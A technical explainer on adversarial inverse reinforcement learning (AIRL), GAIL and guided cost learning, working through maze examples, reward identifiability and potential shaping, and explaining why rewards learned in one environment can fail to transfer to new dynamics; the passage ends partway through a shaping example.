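# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and the transfer of learned rewards to new environments

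## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why learn a reward instead of copying behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of a demonstrator's behaviour to work out which reward function the demonstrator is maximising. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is an inverse method that trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and claimed that its rewards still produce good behaviour after the environment changes, where a copy of the demonstrator's behaviour would fail.

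### A maze as a decision process

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics T(s′|s,a) (the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′), a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

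In a small example maze, cells 1, 2 and 3 form the top row from left to right, and cells 4, 5 and 6 form the bottom row. A wall separates cell 2 from cell 5. The agent starts in cell 1 and can move up, down, left or right; if it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. Cell 3 is the goal. Once there, the agent stays and receives a reward of 1 at every step. The other cells give no reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

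A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. Under the best policy, the goal has value 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, cell 2 has value 9 and cell 1 has value 8.1. Going down from cell 1 leads to cell 4, which is three moves from the goal and has value 7.29, so Q(1, down) = 0.9 × 7.29, or about 6.56. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) compares the value of taking an action with the value of the state. From cell 1, it is 0 for going right and about −1.54 for going down.

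### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as labelled data, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the label. It picks the policy that minimises −Σ log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs, without using a reward. The approach has a long record of success. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the ALVINN project of 1988, in which a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to drive a vehicle from images.

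The best-known weakness of cloning is drift. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, the training data for all variants of cloning cover the states that the demonstrator visited, but not those that the clone reaches through its own errors. If every demonstration in the maze runs 1, 2, 3, the clone has no data on the bottom row, and after a slip into cell 4 its next action is whatever the fitting procedure happened to produce for that cell. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the resulting loop, in which a small deviation leads to a less familiar state, where the policy is less accurate, so the deviation grows.

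The damage from a clone's errors can grow faster than the length of the task. Suppose a clone errs once in 100 steps on average and never returns to the demonstrated route. It spends an average of about 11 steps off the route in a 50-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task. This case is pessimistic, since many real errors are recoverable. The literature review in *Learning When to Stop* (2026) traces the analysis of compounding error to Pomerleau and to Ross and Bagnell, but also cites newer theory that identifies settings where the guarantees for cloning do not worsen with the length of the task.

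Drift can also be corrected without a reward. In interactive methods such as DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the demonstrator supplies the right action in states that the learner's own policy visits. With enough of these labels, the clone will act correctly in all six cells of the maze, but only for that maze.

### When a wall moves

If a new wall separates cells 2 and 3, a perfect copy of the demonstrator walks from cell 1 to cell 2 and then pushes against the wall forever, receiving no reward. An agent that has learned only that cell 3 gives a reward of 1 per step can plan a new route, going down, right, right and up. This longer route has a discounted return of 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56.

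In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) stated the inverse problem in its modern form, as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Their argument for solving it, often repeated in the field, is that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition ..." (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

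Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect the problem to an earlier argument in economics, Robert Lucas's 1976 critique. People change how they make decisions when the rules around them change, so an economist who has only fitted their old decisions cannot predict the new ones. To do that, the economist needs to know what people want. In robotics, Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose designers learned a cost function for foot placement from expert demonstrations. The learned costs allowed the footstep planning to generalise to different terrains.

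The motto is about the demonstrator's true reward, but an algorithm returns just one of the usually many rewards that explain the demonstrations. For example, one such reward penalises the agent by 1 for any action other than "right" in cells 1 and 2, and is zero everywhere else. In the original maze, an agent trained on it walks straight to the goal, as the demonstrator did. After the wall moves, the best way to avoid penalties is to go to cell 2 and push against the wall, because this reward only encodes the copied policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) starts from the same difficulty: the reward behind an optimal policy is not unique, so it is unclear whether a learned reward will carry over to new dynamics.

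The answer matters to people who want AI systems to infer human goals. In 2016 Russell and co-authors formally defined value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to act on the values of the people around it. They described it as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not initially know what that reward is. Such a machine learns from people in some situations and acts in others. If the reward it infers is right only for the situations it learned from, it can behave well there and then pursue something nobody wanted when conditions change.

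### The transfer test

A direct check of the motto takes three steps. Learn a reward from demonstrations in the source environment. Train a new policy on that reward in the target environment, where the dynamics differ. Then score the new policy by the true reward, which the experimenter knows and the learning algorithm never sees. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as a loss:

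suboptimality = (best achievable value in the target) − (value of the policy trained on the learned reward)

Both values use the true reward and the target's dynamics, and zero is a perfect result. Villin and colleagues add an entropy bonus (explained below) to both values and take the worst case over a set of possible targets.

Leaving the entropy bonus aside, the fines score 0 in the original maze and 6.56, the maximum possible loss, in the altered one. The reward that gives 1 in cell 3 scores 0 in both. Good performance in the original maze therefore doesn't show that a reward will work in the altered one. Fu and colleagues also tested AIRL this way, learning a reward in a training environment and optimising it in a test environment with significantly different dynamics.

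### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally. Real demonstrators slip, and under that assumption a single slip rules out every reward for which the step was a mistake, including the true one. Most later methods, AIRL among them, assume instead that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

expected Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

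Here H is the entropy of the action choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The number λ is the temperature. Cao and colleagues give the solution. The definition of Q keeps its form, while V becomes a smoothed maximum over actions:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), with the sum over actions

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

This is the soft-optimal policy. To see why, let m be any probability distribution over the actions in state s. Its value there is Σ m(a)[Q(s,a) − λ log m(a)]. Substituting Q(s,a) = V(s) + λ log π(a|s) gives V(s) minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from m to π. This divergence measures the difference between two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when they are the same, so the value is highest when m = π.

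At a temperature of 1, taking logarithms gives an identity on which AIRL depends:

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a)

The log-probability of an action equals its advantage. If two actions in some state have Q-values of 2 and 1, then V = log(e² + e) ≈ 2.31, the advantages are −0.31 and −1.31, and the agent takes the actions 73% and 27% of the time. Better actions are more probable, and no action has probability zero. As λ falls towards zero, the policy concentrates on the best action, and as λ grows, the action probabilities become more equal.

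Soft-optimal behaviour reveals much more about the reward than perfectly optimal behaviour, because the agent's choice frequencies show how much better one action is than another, not just which is best. With enough data, an observer can calculate every action's advantage from these frequencies. The advantage differs from the reward because it also includes the value of the state the action leads to.

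### Fitting the reward

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart introduced, fits this model of the demonstrator to the recorded actions. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe a reward with adjustable parameters θ, where each value of θ determines a soft-optimal policy. The best θ is the one whose policy gives the recorded actions the highest probability.

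The log-likelihood of a recorded path has one part that comes from the dynamics, which θ does not affect, and one part that is the sum of γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ). (With γ = 1 this is an ordinary likelihood. With γ below 1 it is a discounted version that no longer corresponds to a normalised probability distribution.) By the identity above, each log π equals r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s). Added up along a path, the value terms cancel from one step to the next, provided there are enough demonstrations for their transitions to match the true dynamics. Only the first value survives:

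L(θ) = E over demonstrations [Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] − E[V(s₀)] + constant

The demonstrator should earn a lot under the learned reward, compared with what a soft-optimal agent could expect from the same start. Without the second term, the fit could simply raise the reward everywhere. When θ changes, V(s₀) changes by the expected change in reward along the model's own paths, and so the gradient is a difference of two expectations:

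∇L(θ) = E over demonstrations [Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ)] − E over the model's policy [Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ)]

In the maze, θ has one free number per cell, so each expectation is a count of visits, with later visits discounted. All six numbers start at zero, so the model gives each direction a probability of one quarter. Every demonstration takes the direct route.

| Discounted visits | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
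|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 1.00 | 0.90 | 8.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with zero reward | 2.92 | 1.19 | 3.36 | 1.49 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gradient | −1.92 | −0.29 | +4.74 | −1.49 | −0.73 | −0.30 |

The first update raises the reward of the goal and lowers all the others. Cell 2's reward falls even though the cell is on the demonstrated route, because a random walker spends more time there than the demonstrator does. The updates shrink as the model's visits approach the demonstrator's.

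The word "causal" in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning means that the entropy bonus covers only the agent's choices, given what it knows at the time. An older version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, weights each whole path by the exponential of its total reward. The two agree in a deterministic environment. In a random one, Gleave and Toyer warn, multiplying the older formula by the transition probabilities yields a model that seeks out risk. For a shortcut that works one time in ten, this subtracts only log 10, about 2.3 units, from the reward for success, however terrible the other nine outcomes are. Fu and colleagues place AIRL in the causal framework, but the path probability they write down has the form that Gleave and Toyer warn against, so their derivation is best justified when the dynamics are deterministic.

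The gradient can also be hard to compute, because its second expectation depends on a policy that changes with every update. The algorithm in Gleave and Toyer's primer solves for that policy from scratch each time, using the known dynamics. This is trivial with six cells, but it can't be done exactly for a simulated robot with continuous joint angles and unknown physics. Adversarial methods instead estimate the expectation from samples of the learner's own behaviour.

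## How do adversarial methods turn demonstrations into a training signal?

Adversarial methods use a classifier to compare samples from the demonstrator with samples from the learner. The classifier's output becomes the learner's reward. The idea came from image generation.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images. The discriminator takes a sample x and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. Training alternates between the two. The discriminator's update raises

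E over data [log D(x)] + E over generator [log(1 − D(x))]

and the generator's update lowers it. For a fixed generator, as Gleave and Toyer recount, the best discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

With this discriminator, the objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data distribution and the generator's distribution. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same, so the generator does best when it reproduces the data distribution exactly. D is then 0.5 for every sample.

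### GAIL: copying visits with a discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied this scheme to behaviour. In its method, GAIL, the learner's policy is the generator and the samples are state-action pairs.

The theory behind GAIL concerns a policy's occupancy measure:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted visits from the maze table, split up by action. Each occupancy measure comes from only one policy, so a learner whose visits match the demonstrator's has copied the demonstrator's policy. Ho and Ermon proved that if maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward with no restriction on it, a policy trained on that reward has the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator. Someone who only wants the policy could therefore skip the reward and try to match the visits directly.

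Exact matching is a bad target when the demonstrations are few. Most state-action pairs in a large environment never appear in the recordings, and an exact match would forbid the learner from ever visiting them. GAIL uses a softer objective instead, with λ as the weight on the policy's entropy H:

minimise JS(ρ_learner, ρ_demonstrator) − λH(π)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a discriminator can estimate from samples. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning solves for the policy inside its search for a reward. When the set of possible rewards is unrestricted, the order can be swapped, as *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes in its summary of GAIL. This allows an algorithm that repeats three small steps:

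1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator that raises log D on the demonstrator's pairs and log(1 − D) on the learner's.
3. Give the learner a reward of −log(1 − D(s,a)) for each pair, and improve the policy by one step of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can move at once.

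In Ho and Ermon's notation, D is high on the learner's pairs and log D is a cost. The steps above use the opposite convention, which AIRL and *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) also use.

Suppose the learner in the maze starts by choosing each direction a quarter of the time. The demonstrator makes 1.00 discounted moves right from cell 1, and the learner makes 2.92/4 = 0.73. For this move, the best discriminator outputs D = 1.00/(1.00 + 0.73) = 0.58, which gives a reward of −log(1 − D) = −log 0.42 = 0.86. Moving right from cell 2 has D = 0.75 and a reward of 1.39. The demonstrator never moves down from cell 1, so that move has D = 0 and a reward of 0. The next policy step makes moves to the right more likely.

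Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrators they had trained with TRPO on the true cost. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never passed 60% of the demonstrator's performance. On one task, Reacher, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needed a lot of interaction with the environment, about as much as it had taken to train the demonstrators.

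### Why GAIL's discriminator is not a reward

Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere, so every state-action pair gets the same reward, −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. In the maze, pushing against a wall is rewarded as much as standing on the goal. A new policy trained on this signal would not learn where to go. Fu and colleagues call the discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason, and Osa and colleagues do not fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning.

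The discriminator's output depends on the learner's current policy, so saving a discriminator from earlier in training does not solve the problem. Suppose a demonstrator takes one action 80% of the time and another 20%, while the learner currently takes them 90% and 10% of the time. The optimal D is 0.8/1.7 = 0.47 for the first action and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for the second. GAIL therefore gives a higher reward to the action the demonstrator takes less often. This helps correct the current learner, which takes that action too rarely, but it reverses the demonstrator's preferences.

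D settles at exactly 0.5 only if the entropy weight λ is zero, as it was in all of Ho and Ermon's tasks except Reacher. With a positive λ, the learner ends up slightly more random than the demonstrator, and D still varies a little, which offsets the entropy bonus.

### Guided cost learning

A second line of work started from inverse reinforcement learning and arrived at a similar loop. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, used the maximum entropy model of whole paths, in which a path τ with total learned reward R(τ) has probability exp(R(τ))/Z. (They write in terms of costs, which are negative rewards.) Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over every possible path, and the log-likelihood to maximise is

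E over demonstrations [R(τ)] − log Z

Here log Z takes the place of the starting state's value in the maximum causal entropy version. A robot has far too many possible paths for anyone to add them up, so guided cost learning estimates Z by importance sampling. The learner draws paths from a distribution q that it can sample from, and the algorithm divides each term by the path's probability under q:

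Z = E over q [exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)]

This average is correct in expectation for any q that gives every path some probability, but it can be very noisy. Suppose there are only two paths, each with a total reward of 1, so that Z = 2e, or about 5.44. A learner that takes the first path 99% of the time gets an estimate of 2.75 from each sample of the first path and 272 from each sample of the second. A batch of 20 samples has an 82% chance of missing the second path, in which case the estimate is about half the true value.

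The best q is proportional to exp(R(τ)), because then every sample gives exactly Z. This q is the path distribution of a soft-optimal learner for the current reward. Finn, Levine and Abbeel therefore improve the learner and the reward together. Their algorithm runs the learner, adds the new paths to a pool, uses the pool to update the reward, and then takes a limited step to improve the learner under the new reward.

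Finn, Levine and Abbeel also had to add the demonstrations to the pool of sampled paths when they used small batches. Otherwise, no sampled path may lie near the demonstrations, and the fit can then raise the reward there indefinitely without raising its estimate of Z. They report that this happened often. With the demonstrations included, a real robot arm learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack.

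### Putting the policy inside the discriminator

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that guided cost learning is a GAN with an unusual discriminator:

D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + q(τ))

The algorithm has access to the learner's policy, so it can calculate q(τ) and insert it into the formula. If the environment's transitions are random, their probabilities appear in both terms and cancel. Only f has to be learned, and it equals R(τ) − log Z, where log Z is one extra trainable number.

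This formula matches the best discriminator D* when exp(f(τ)) is the probability of the path under the demonstrator, whatever the learner is doing. The best f therefore stays the same as the learner improves, even though the best D changes. GAIL's discriminator has no such fixed part, so Finn, Christiano and colleagues say that a cost function cannot be recovered from it.

The proof of the equivalence has three steps. First, the discriminator's loss is lowest when Z equals the importance-sampling estimate of the sum over paths, with half the samples from the demonstrator and half from the learner. Second, at this value of Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the reward parameters equals the gradient of the maximum entropy loss estimated from the same samples. Third, the learner receives log D(τ) − log(1 − D(τ)) = f(τ) − log q(τ) as its reward. On average, this reward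 equals the learned return plus the learner's entropy, minus a constant, and guided cost learning maximises the same quantity when it updates its sampler.

Since this method needs the policy's probabilities, behavioural cloning would also be possible. Finn, Christiano and colleagues argue that the adversarial route does better when the policy is too simple to represent everything the demonstrator does. Suppose drivers pass a tree on the left half the time and on the right the other half, and the policy can only express one average steering angle with some spread. Cloning centres the policy on the tree, because that best covers both groups. A policy trained on a learned reward can avoid the tree by choosing one side, though it loses some of the demonstrators' variety, because the space between the two routes has a low reward.

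### Why whole paths make poor training examples

Finn, Christiano and colleagues ran no experiments. Fu and colleagues implemented the method, named it GAN-GCL (GCL stands for guided cost learning), and found that it failed on all but the simplest of their imitation tasks. They blame the high variance of estimates made from whole paths.

The variance arises because the ratio exp(f(τ))/q(τ) that weights each sample is, like the probability of a path, a product over the path's steps. After 100 steps, the ratio is about 13,800 if each step contributes a factor of 1.1, and about 0.00003 if each contributes 0.9. A few paths then dominate the estimate, which can change greatly from one batch to the next.

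Long paths also make the classifier's job too easy. Suppose each step of a demonstration shifts the log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), by 0.1 towards the demonstrator. From one step, the discriminator outputs 0.525. From a path of 100 such steps, it outputs 0.99995. Differentiating the discriminator's objective gives

E over demonstrations [(1 − D)∇f] − E over learner [D∇f]

so a demonstration that the discriminator classifies with near certainty has almost no influence on f. The same is true of a learner's path with D close to zero. In addition, each path provides only one label. Fu and colleagues used 50 demonstrations in these tests, which gave the trajectory-level discriminator 50 positive examples, whereas a discriminator of single steps has one for every recorded action. They report that the trajectory-level version easily overfitted and gave the policy a poor signal.

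### The single-step discriminator

AIRL applies the same formula to one state and one action at a time:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

Here π is the learner's current policy. The policy's reward follows from taking logarithms:

log D = f − log(exp(f) + π)

log(1 − D) = log π − log(exp(f) + π)

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π

The expected value of −log π in a state is the entropy of the learner's action choice, so the learner's expected total reward along a path is the expected total of f plus an entropy bonus with a temperature of 1. The policy update is therefore entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with f as the reward, and its solution is the soft-optimal policy for f.

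This reward contains the learner's own log-probabilities, which change as the policy changes, and this complicates training in practice. A small policy step with log π held at its old value moves in the right direction, but solving the problem completely with the old values would overshoot. Some reinforcement learning methods also add their own entropy bonus. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that using one such method, soft actor-critic (SAC), made AIRL imitate more efficiently, but they argue that its extra entropy term distorts a reward meant for transfer.

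The best f for a fixed learner follows from the formula for D*. Let d_E(s) and d_π(s) be the discounted visits of the demonstrator and the learner to state s, and let π_E be the demonstrator's policy. Setting D equal to D* gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s))

When the learner matches the demonstrator, the two visit counts are equal, so the last term is zero. This leaves f = log π_E, which is the demonstrator's advantage if the demonstrator is soft-optimal at a temperature of 1.

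An example with one state and two actions shows how f differs from the signals that vanish. The demonstrator takes action 1 with probability 0.8 and action 2 with probability 0.2. The learner starts at 0.5 for each. Each episode is one choice, so both agents visit the state equally often, and the best f is log 0.8 = −0.22 for action 1 and log 0.2 = −1.61 for action 2.

| | Action 1, before | Action 2, before | Action 1, converged | Action 2, converged |
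|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Best D | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| f | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| AIRL policy's reward, f − log π | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| GAIL policy's reward, −log(1 − D) | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Before convergence, both methods push the learner towards action 1. At convergence, both give every action the same policy reward. In AIRL, the information about the demonstrator remains in f, whose values for the two actions differ by 1.39, the logarithm of 0.8/0.2. Someone who wants a reward from AIRL therefore has to save f instead of the signal that trained the policy.

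### What the equivalence assumes

The claim that AIRL performs maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning depends on a comparison of gradients. The discriminator's gradient weights the demonstrator's samples by 1 − D and the learner's by D. If exp(f) equals the learner's policy in every state, D is 0.5 everywhere and the gradient becomes

½ (E over demonstrations [∇f] − E over learner [∇f])

This is half the maximum entropy gradient, and the factor of one half only changes the step size. Gleave and Toyer prove the result for deterministic environments without discounting. They have to assume that f is already the soft advantage for some reward and that the policy is already soft-optimal for that reward.

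The assumption about f can fail on the first update. Suppose that in the two-action example f starts at 0 for both actions and the learner chooses each action half of the time, which is soft-optimal for this f. This f is not an advantage, because exp(f) sums to 2 over the two actions instead of 1. D is 0.67 for both actions, and the discriminator's gradient is −0.07 for action 1 and −0.27 for action 2, while the maximum entropy gradient is +0.30 and −0.30. The discriminator's update therefore lowers f even for the action that the demonstrator prefers, although it lowers f more for the other action. If f starts at log 0.5 for both actions, the discriminator's gradient is +0.15 and −0.15, half of the maximum entropy values.

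The more important assumption is that the policy is optimal for the current f at every step. In their appendix, Fu and colleagues state that their gradient matches the maximum entropy one when the policy maximises its objective. In practice, the algorithm makes a limited policy update and then trains the discriminator again, so the policy lags behind f. The maximum entropy gradient depends on the states a soft-optimal agent would visit, but the discriminator's gradient uses the states the learner visits instead.

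In the maze, the lag distorts f. The demonstrator always goes right from cells 1 and 2, so log π_E is 0 for both moves. But while the learner still wanders at random, the best f is log(1.00/2.92) = −1.07 for going right from cell 1 and log(0.90/1.19) = −0.28 for going right from cell 2. The difference of 0.79 comes only from where the learner has spent its time. It disappears if the learner catches up, but some of it stays in the learned reward if training stops early.

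The policy is not guaranteed to become optimal for the current f. Gleave and Toyer point out that f may never be a soft advantage during training, so their theorem does not prove convergence. They regard it as an intuition for why AIRL often works. They add that people routinely use AIRL with discounting, where it no longer matches the maximum entropy objective. Updating the policy several times after each discriminator step is a partial remedy, because it leaves the policy closer to optimal for the current f. Zhang and colleagues do this mainly to counter overfitting in the discriminator.

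### A perfect f still copies the policy

Even if training succeeds completely, the f of this basic version does not carry over to new dynamics. At the optimum, f = log π_E, so the values of exp(f) in each state add up to 1. Suppose an agent uses this f as its reward in an environment with the same states and actions but any dynamics at all. Setting V(s) = 0 everywhere solves the equations for the soft-optimal policy:

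Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ × 0 = f(s,a)

V(s) = log Σ exp(f(s,a)) = log 1 = 0

π(a|s) = exp(f(s,a)) = π_E(a|s)

With a discount factor below 1, this is the only solution. It does not depend on the dynamics, so the new agent repeats the demonstrator's action probabilities no matter where the walls are. Fu and colleagues describe this advantage function as a heavily "entangled" reward and observed the same copying in their experiments. The full version of AIRL therefore splits f into a reward and a second term meant to absorb the value of future states.

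## Why do many reward functions explain the same behaviour, and why does that matter in a new environment?

The function f that the basic version of AIRL learns and the demonstrator's true reward lead to the same behaviour in the source environment, so we cannot tell them apart using demonstrations from that environment, however many we have. Many other rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. The main reason is potential shaping, a transformation that changes a reward without changing which behaviour is best under it.

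### Potential shaping

Potential shaping began as a way to speed up reinforcement learning. When the true reward comes only at the end of a long task, a designer may add smaller rewards along the way as hints, but careless hints can change what the agent learns to do. Suppose the designer of the maze adds a bonus of 3 for every move from cell 1 to cell 2. Going to the goal from cell 1 is now worth 3 + 8.1 = 11.1, but moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that lack the following form:

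r̂(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. In the maze, a potential of 3.33 in cell 2 and zero elsewhere still adds a reward of 0.9 × 3.33 = 3 for entering cell 2, but it subtracts 3.33 for leaving. If the agent leaves one step later, the discounted penalty is also 3, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth.

The same cancellation happens along any path. Over n steps, the added terms come to

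[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. As the path gets longer, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This amount depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does, so the best behaviour stays the same.

Shaping the reward with a potential Φ lowers every Q(s,a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so the advantages do not change (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) derives the same result for soft-optimal policies. In that case V(s) is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values in a state, so it falls by Φ(s) when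 they all do, and the policy π = exp((Q − V)/λ) does not change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes to the reward guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour. Multiplication does not preserve soft-optimal behaviour. In the earlier example of two actions worth 2 and 1, doubling both values raises the probability of the better action from 73% to 88%. An observer who knows the demonstrator's temperature can therefore work out the scale of the reward, but not the potential.

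The cancellation works only if the new agent uses the same discount factor γ as the shaping term. The potential must also be zero in any state where an episode can end, because otherwise the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) makes some endings more attractive than others.

### One reward for each value function

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, Cao and colleagues worked out every reward of the form f(s,a) that fits. Their Theorem 1 starts from the observed policy π, which gives every action some probability, and from any function v that assigns a number to each state. There is exactly one reward for which π is the soft-optimal policy and v is the value function:

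f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′), with the sum over next states

Substituting v for V in the soft-optimal equations confirms this:

Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s)

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s)

The last step holds because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. With a discount factor below 1, the equations have only one solution, so f has only one value function. A different reward can't have the same π and v, because the equation for Q determines f once Q and v are known.

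The observed policy therefore places no limit on v. Cao and colleagues explain this by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of observations. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk unknown numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent observations, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves n free numbers, which are the values v(s). In the maze, the reward has 24 unknowns and the policy supplies 18 observations, so 6 numbers stay free. One of the six is harmless, because raising v by c in every cell adds the same amount, (1 − γ)c, to every reward. The other five can change behaviour in a new environment.

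If v is the demonstrator's true value function, the formula returns the true reward. If v is zero everywhere, it returns λ log π, which at a temperature of 1 is the f of basic AIRL. A demonstrator with this reward would have no reason to consider future rewards. Cao and colleagues call such a demonstrator myopic and remark that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume one.

Any two rewards in this family differ by a form of potential shaping that uses the average potential of the next state under the source dynamics T, rather than the potential of the actual next state. This change has no effect in the source environment, but it can ruin transfer.

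### Where the next state enters the reward

A shaped reward can take two forms:

next-state form: r̂(s,a,s′) = r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

state-action form: r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The next-state form uses the state where the agent arrives, so the potentials cancel along every path under any dynamics. The state-action form instead builds a prediction of that state into the reward for the action. If new dynamics send the agent somewhere else, the prediction is wrong and the potentials no longer cancel. Fu and colleagues use the state-action form to show why a shaped reward can fail when the dynamics change.

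In the maze, we can use each cell's value under the best policy as its potential: 8.1, 9 and 10 in the top row, and 7.29, 8.1 and 9 in the bottom row. In the original maze, the next-state and state-action forms both give a reward of 0 for each step of the direct route and −1.54 for going down from cell 1. If a new wall separates cells 2 and 3, an agent that pushes right from cell 2 stays there, so the next-state form gives 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 for each push. The state-action form still gives 0, as if the agent had reached cell 3.

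| Discounted total from cell 1, with the new wall | True reward | Next-state form | State-action form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to cell 2 and push against the wall | 0 | −8.10 | 0 |
| Take the detour to the goal | 6.56 | −1.54 | −1.54 |

The next-state form favours the detour by 6.56, exactly as the true reward does. The state-action form favours the wall.

The distortion has a simple formula. If the new dynamics are T′, training on the state-action form leads to the same policy as training on the true reward plus

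γ [Σ T(s′|s,a)Φ(s′) − Σ T′(s′|s,a)Φ(s′)]

For a push against the new wall, this is 0.9 × (10 − 9) = 0.9. An agent that pushes forever collects 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, the value of cell 2 before the wall appeared. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that if Φ is the soft value function from the source environment, adding this distortion to the true reward makes the old policy soft-optimal under any new dynamics. The f of basic AIRL is the true reward shaped by this potential, which also explains why an agent trained on it copies the demonstrator.

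Folding can lead to worse results than getting stuck. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. The only action in A or B leads back to S. The true reward is +1 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B. With a discount factor of 1 and potentials of 0 for S, 1 for A and −1 for B, shaping moves each payment one step earlier:

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward, folded into actions |
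|---|---|---|
| S, action a | 0 | +1 |
| S, action b | 0 | −1 |
| A, return to S | +1 | 0 |
| B, return to S | −1 | 0 |

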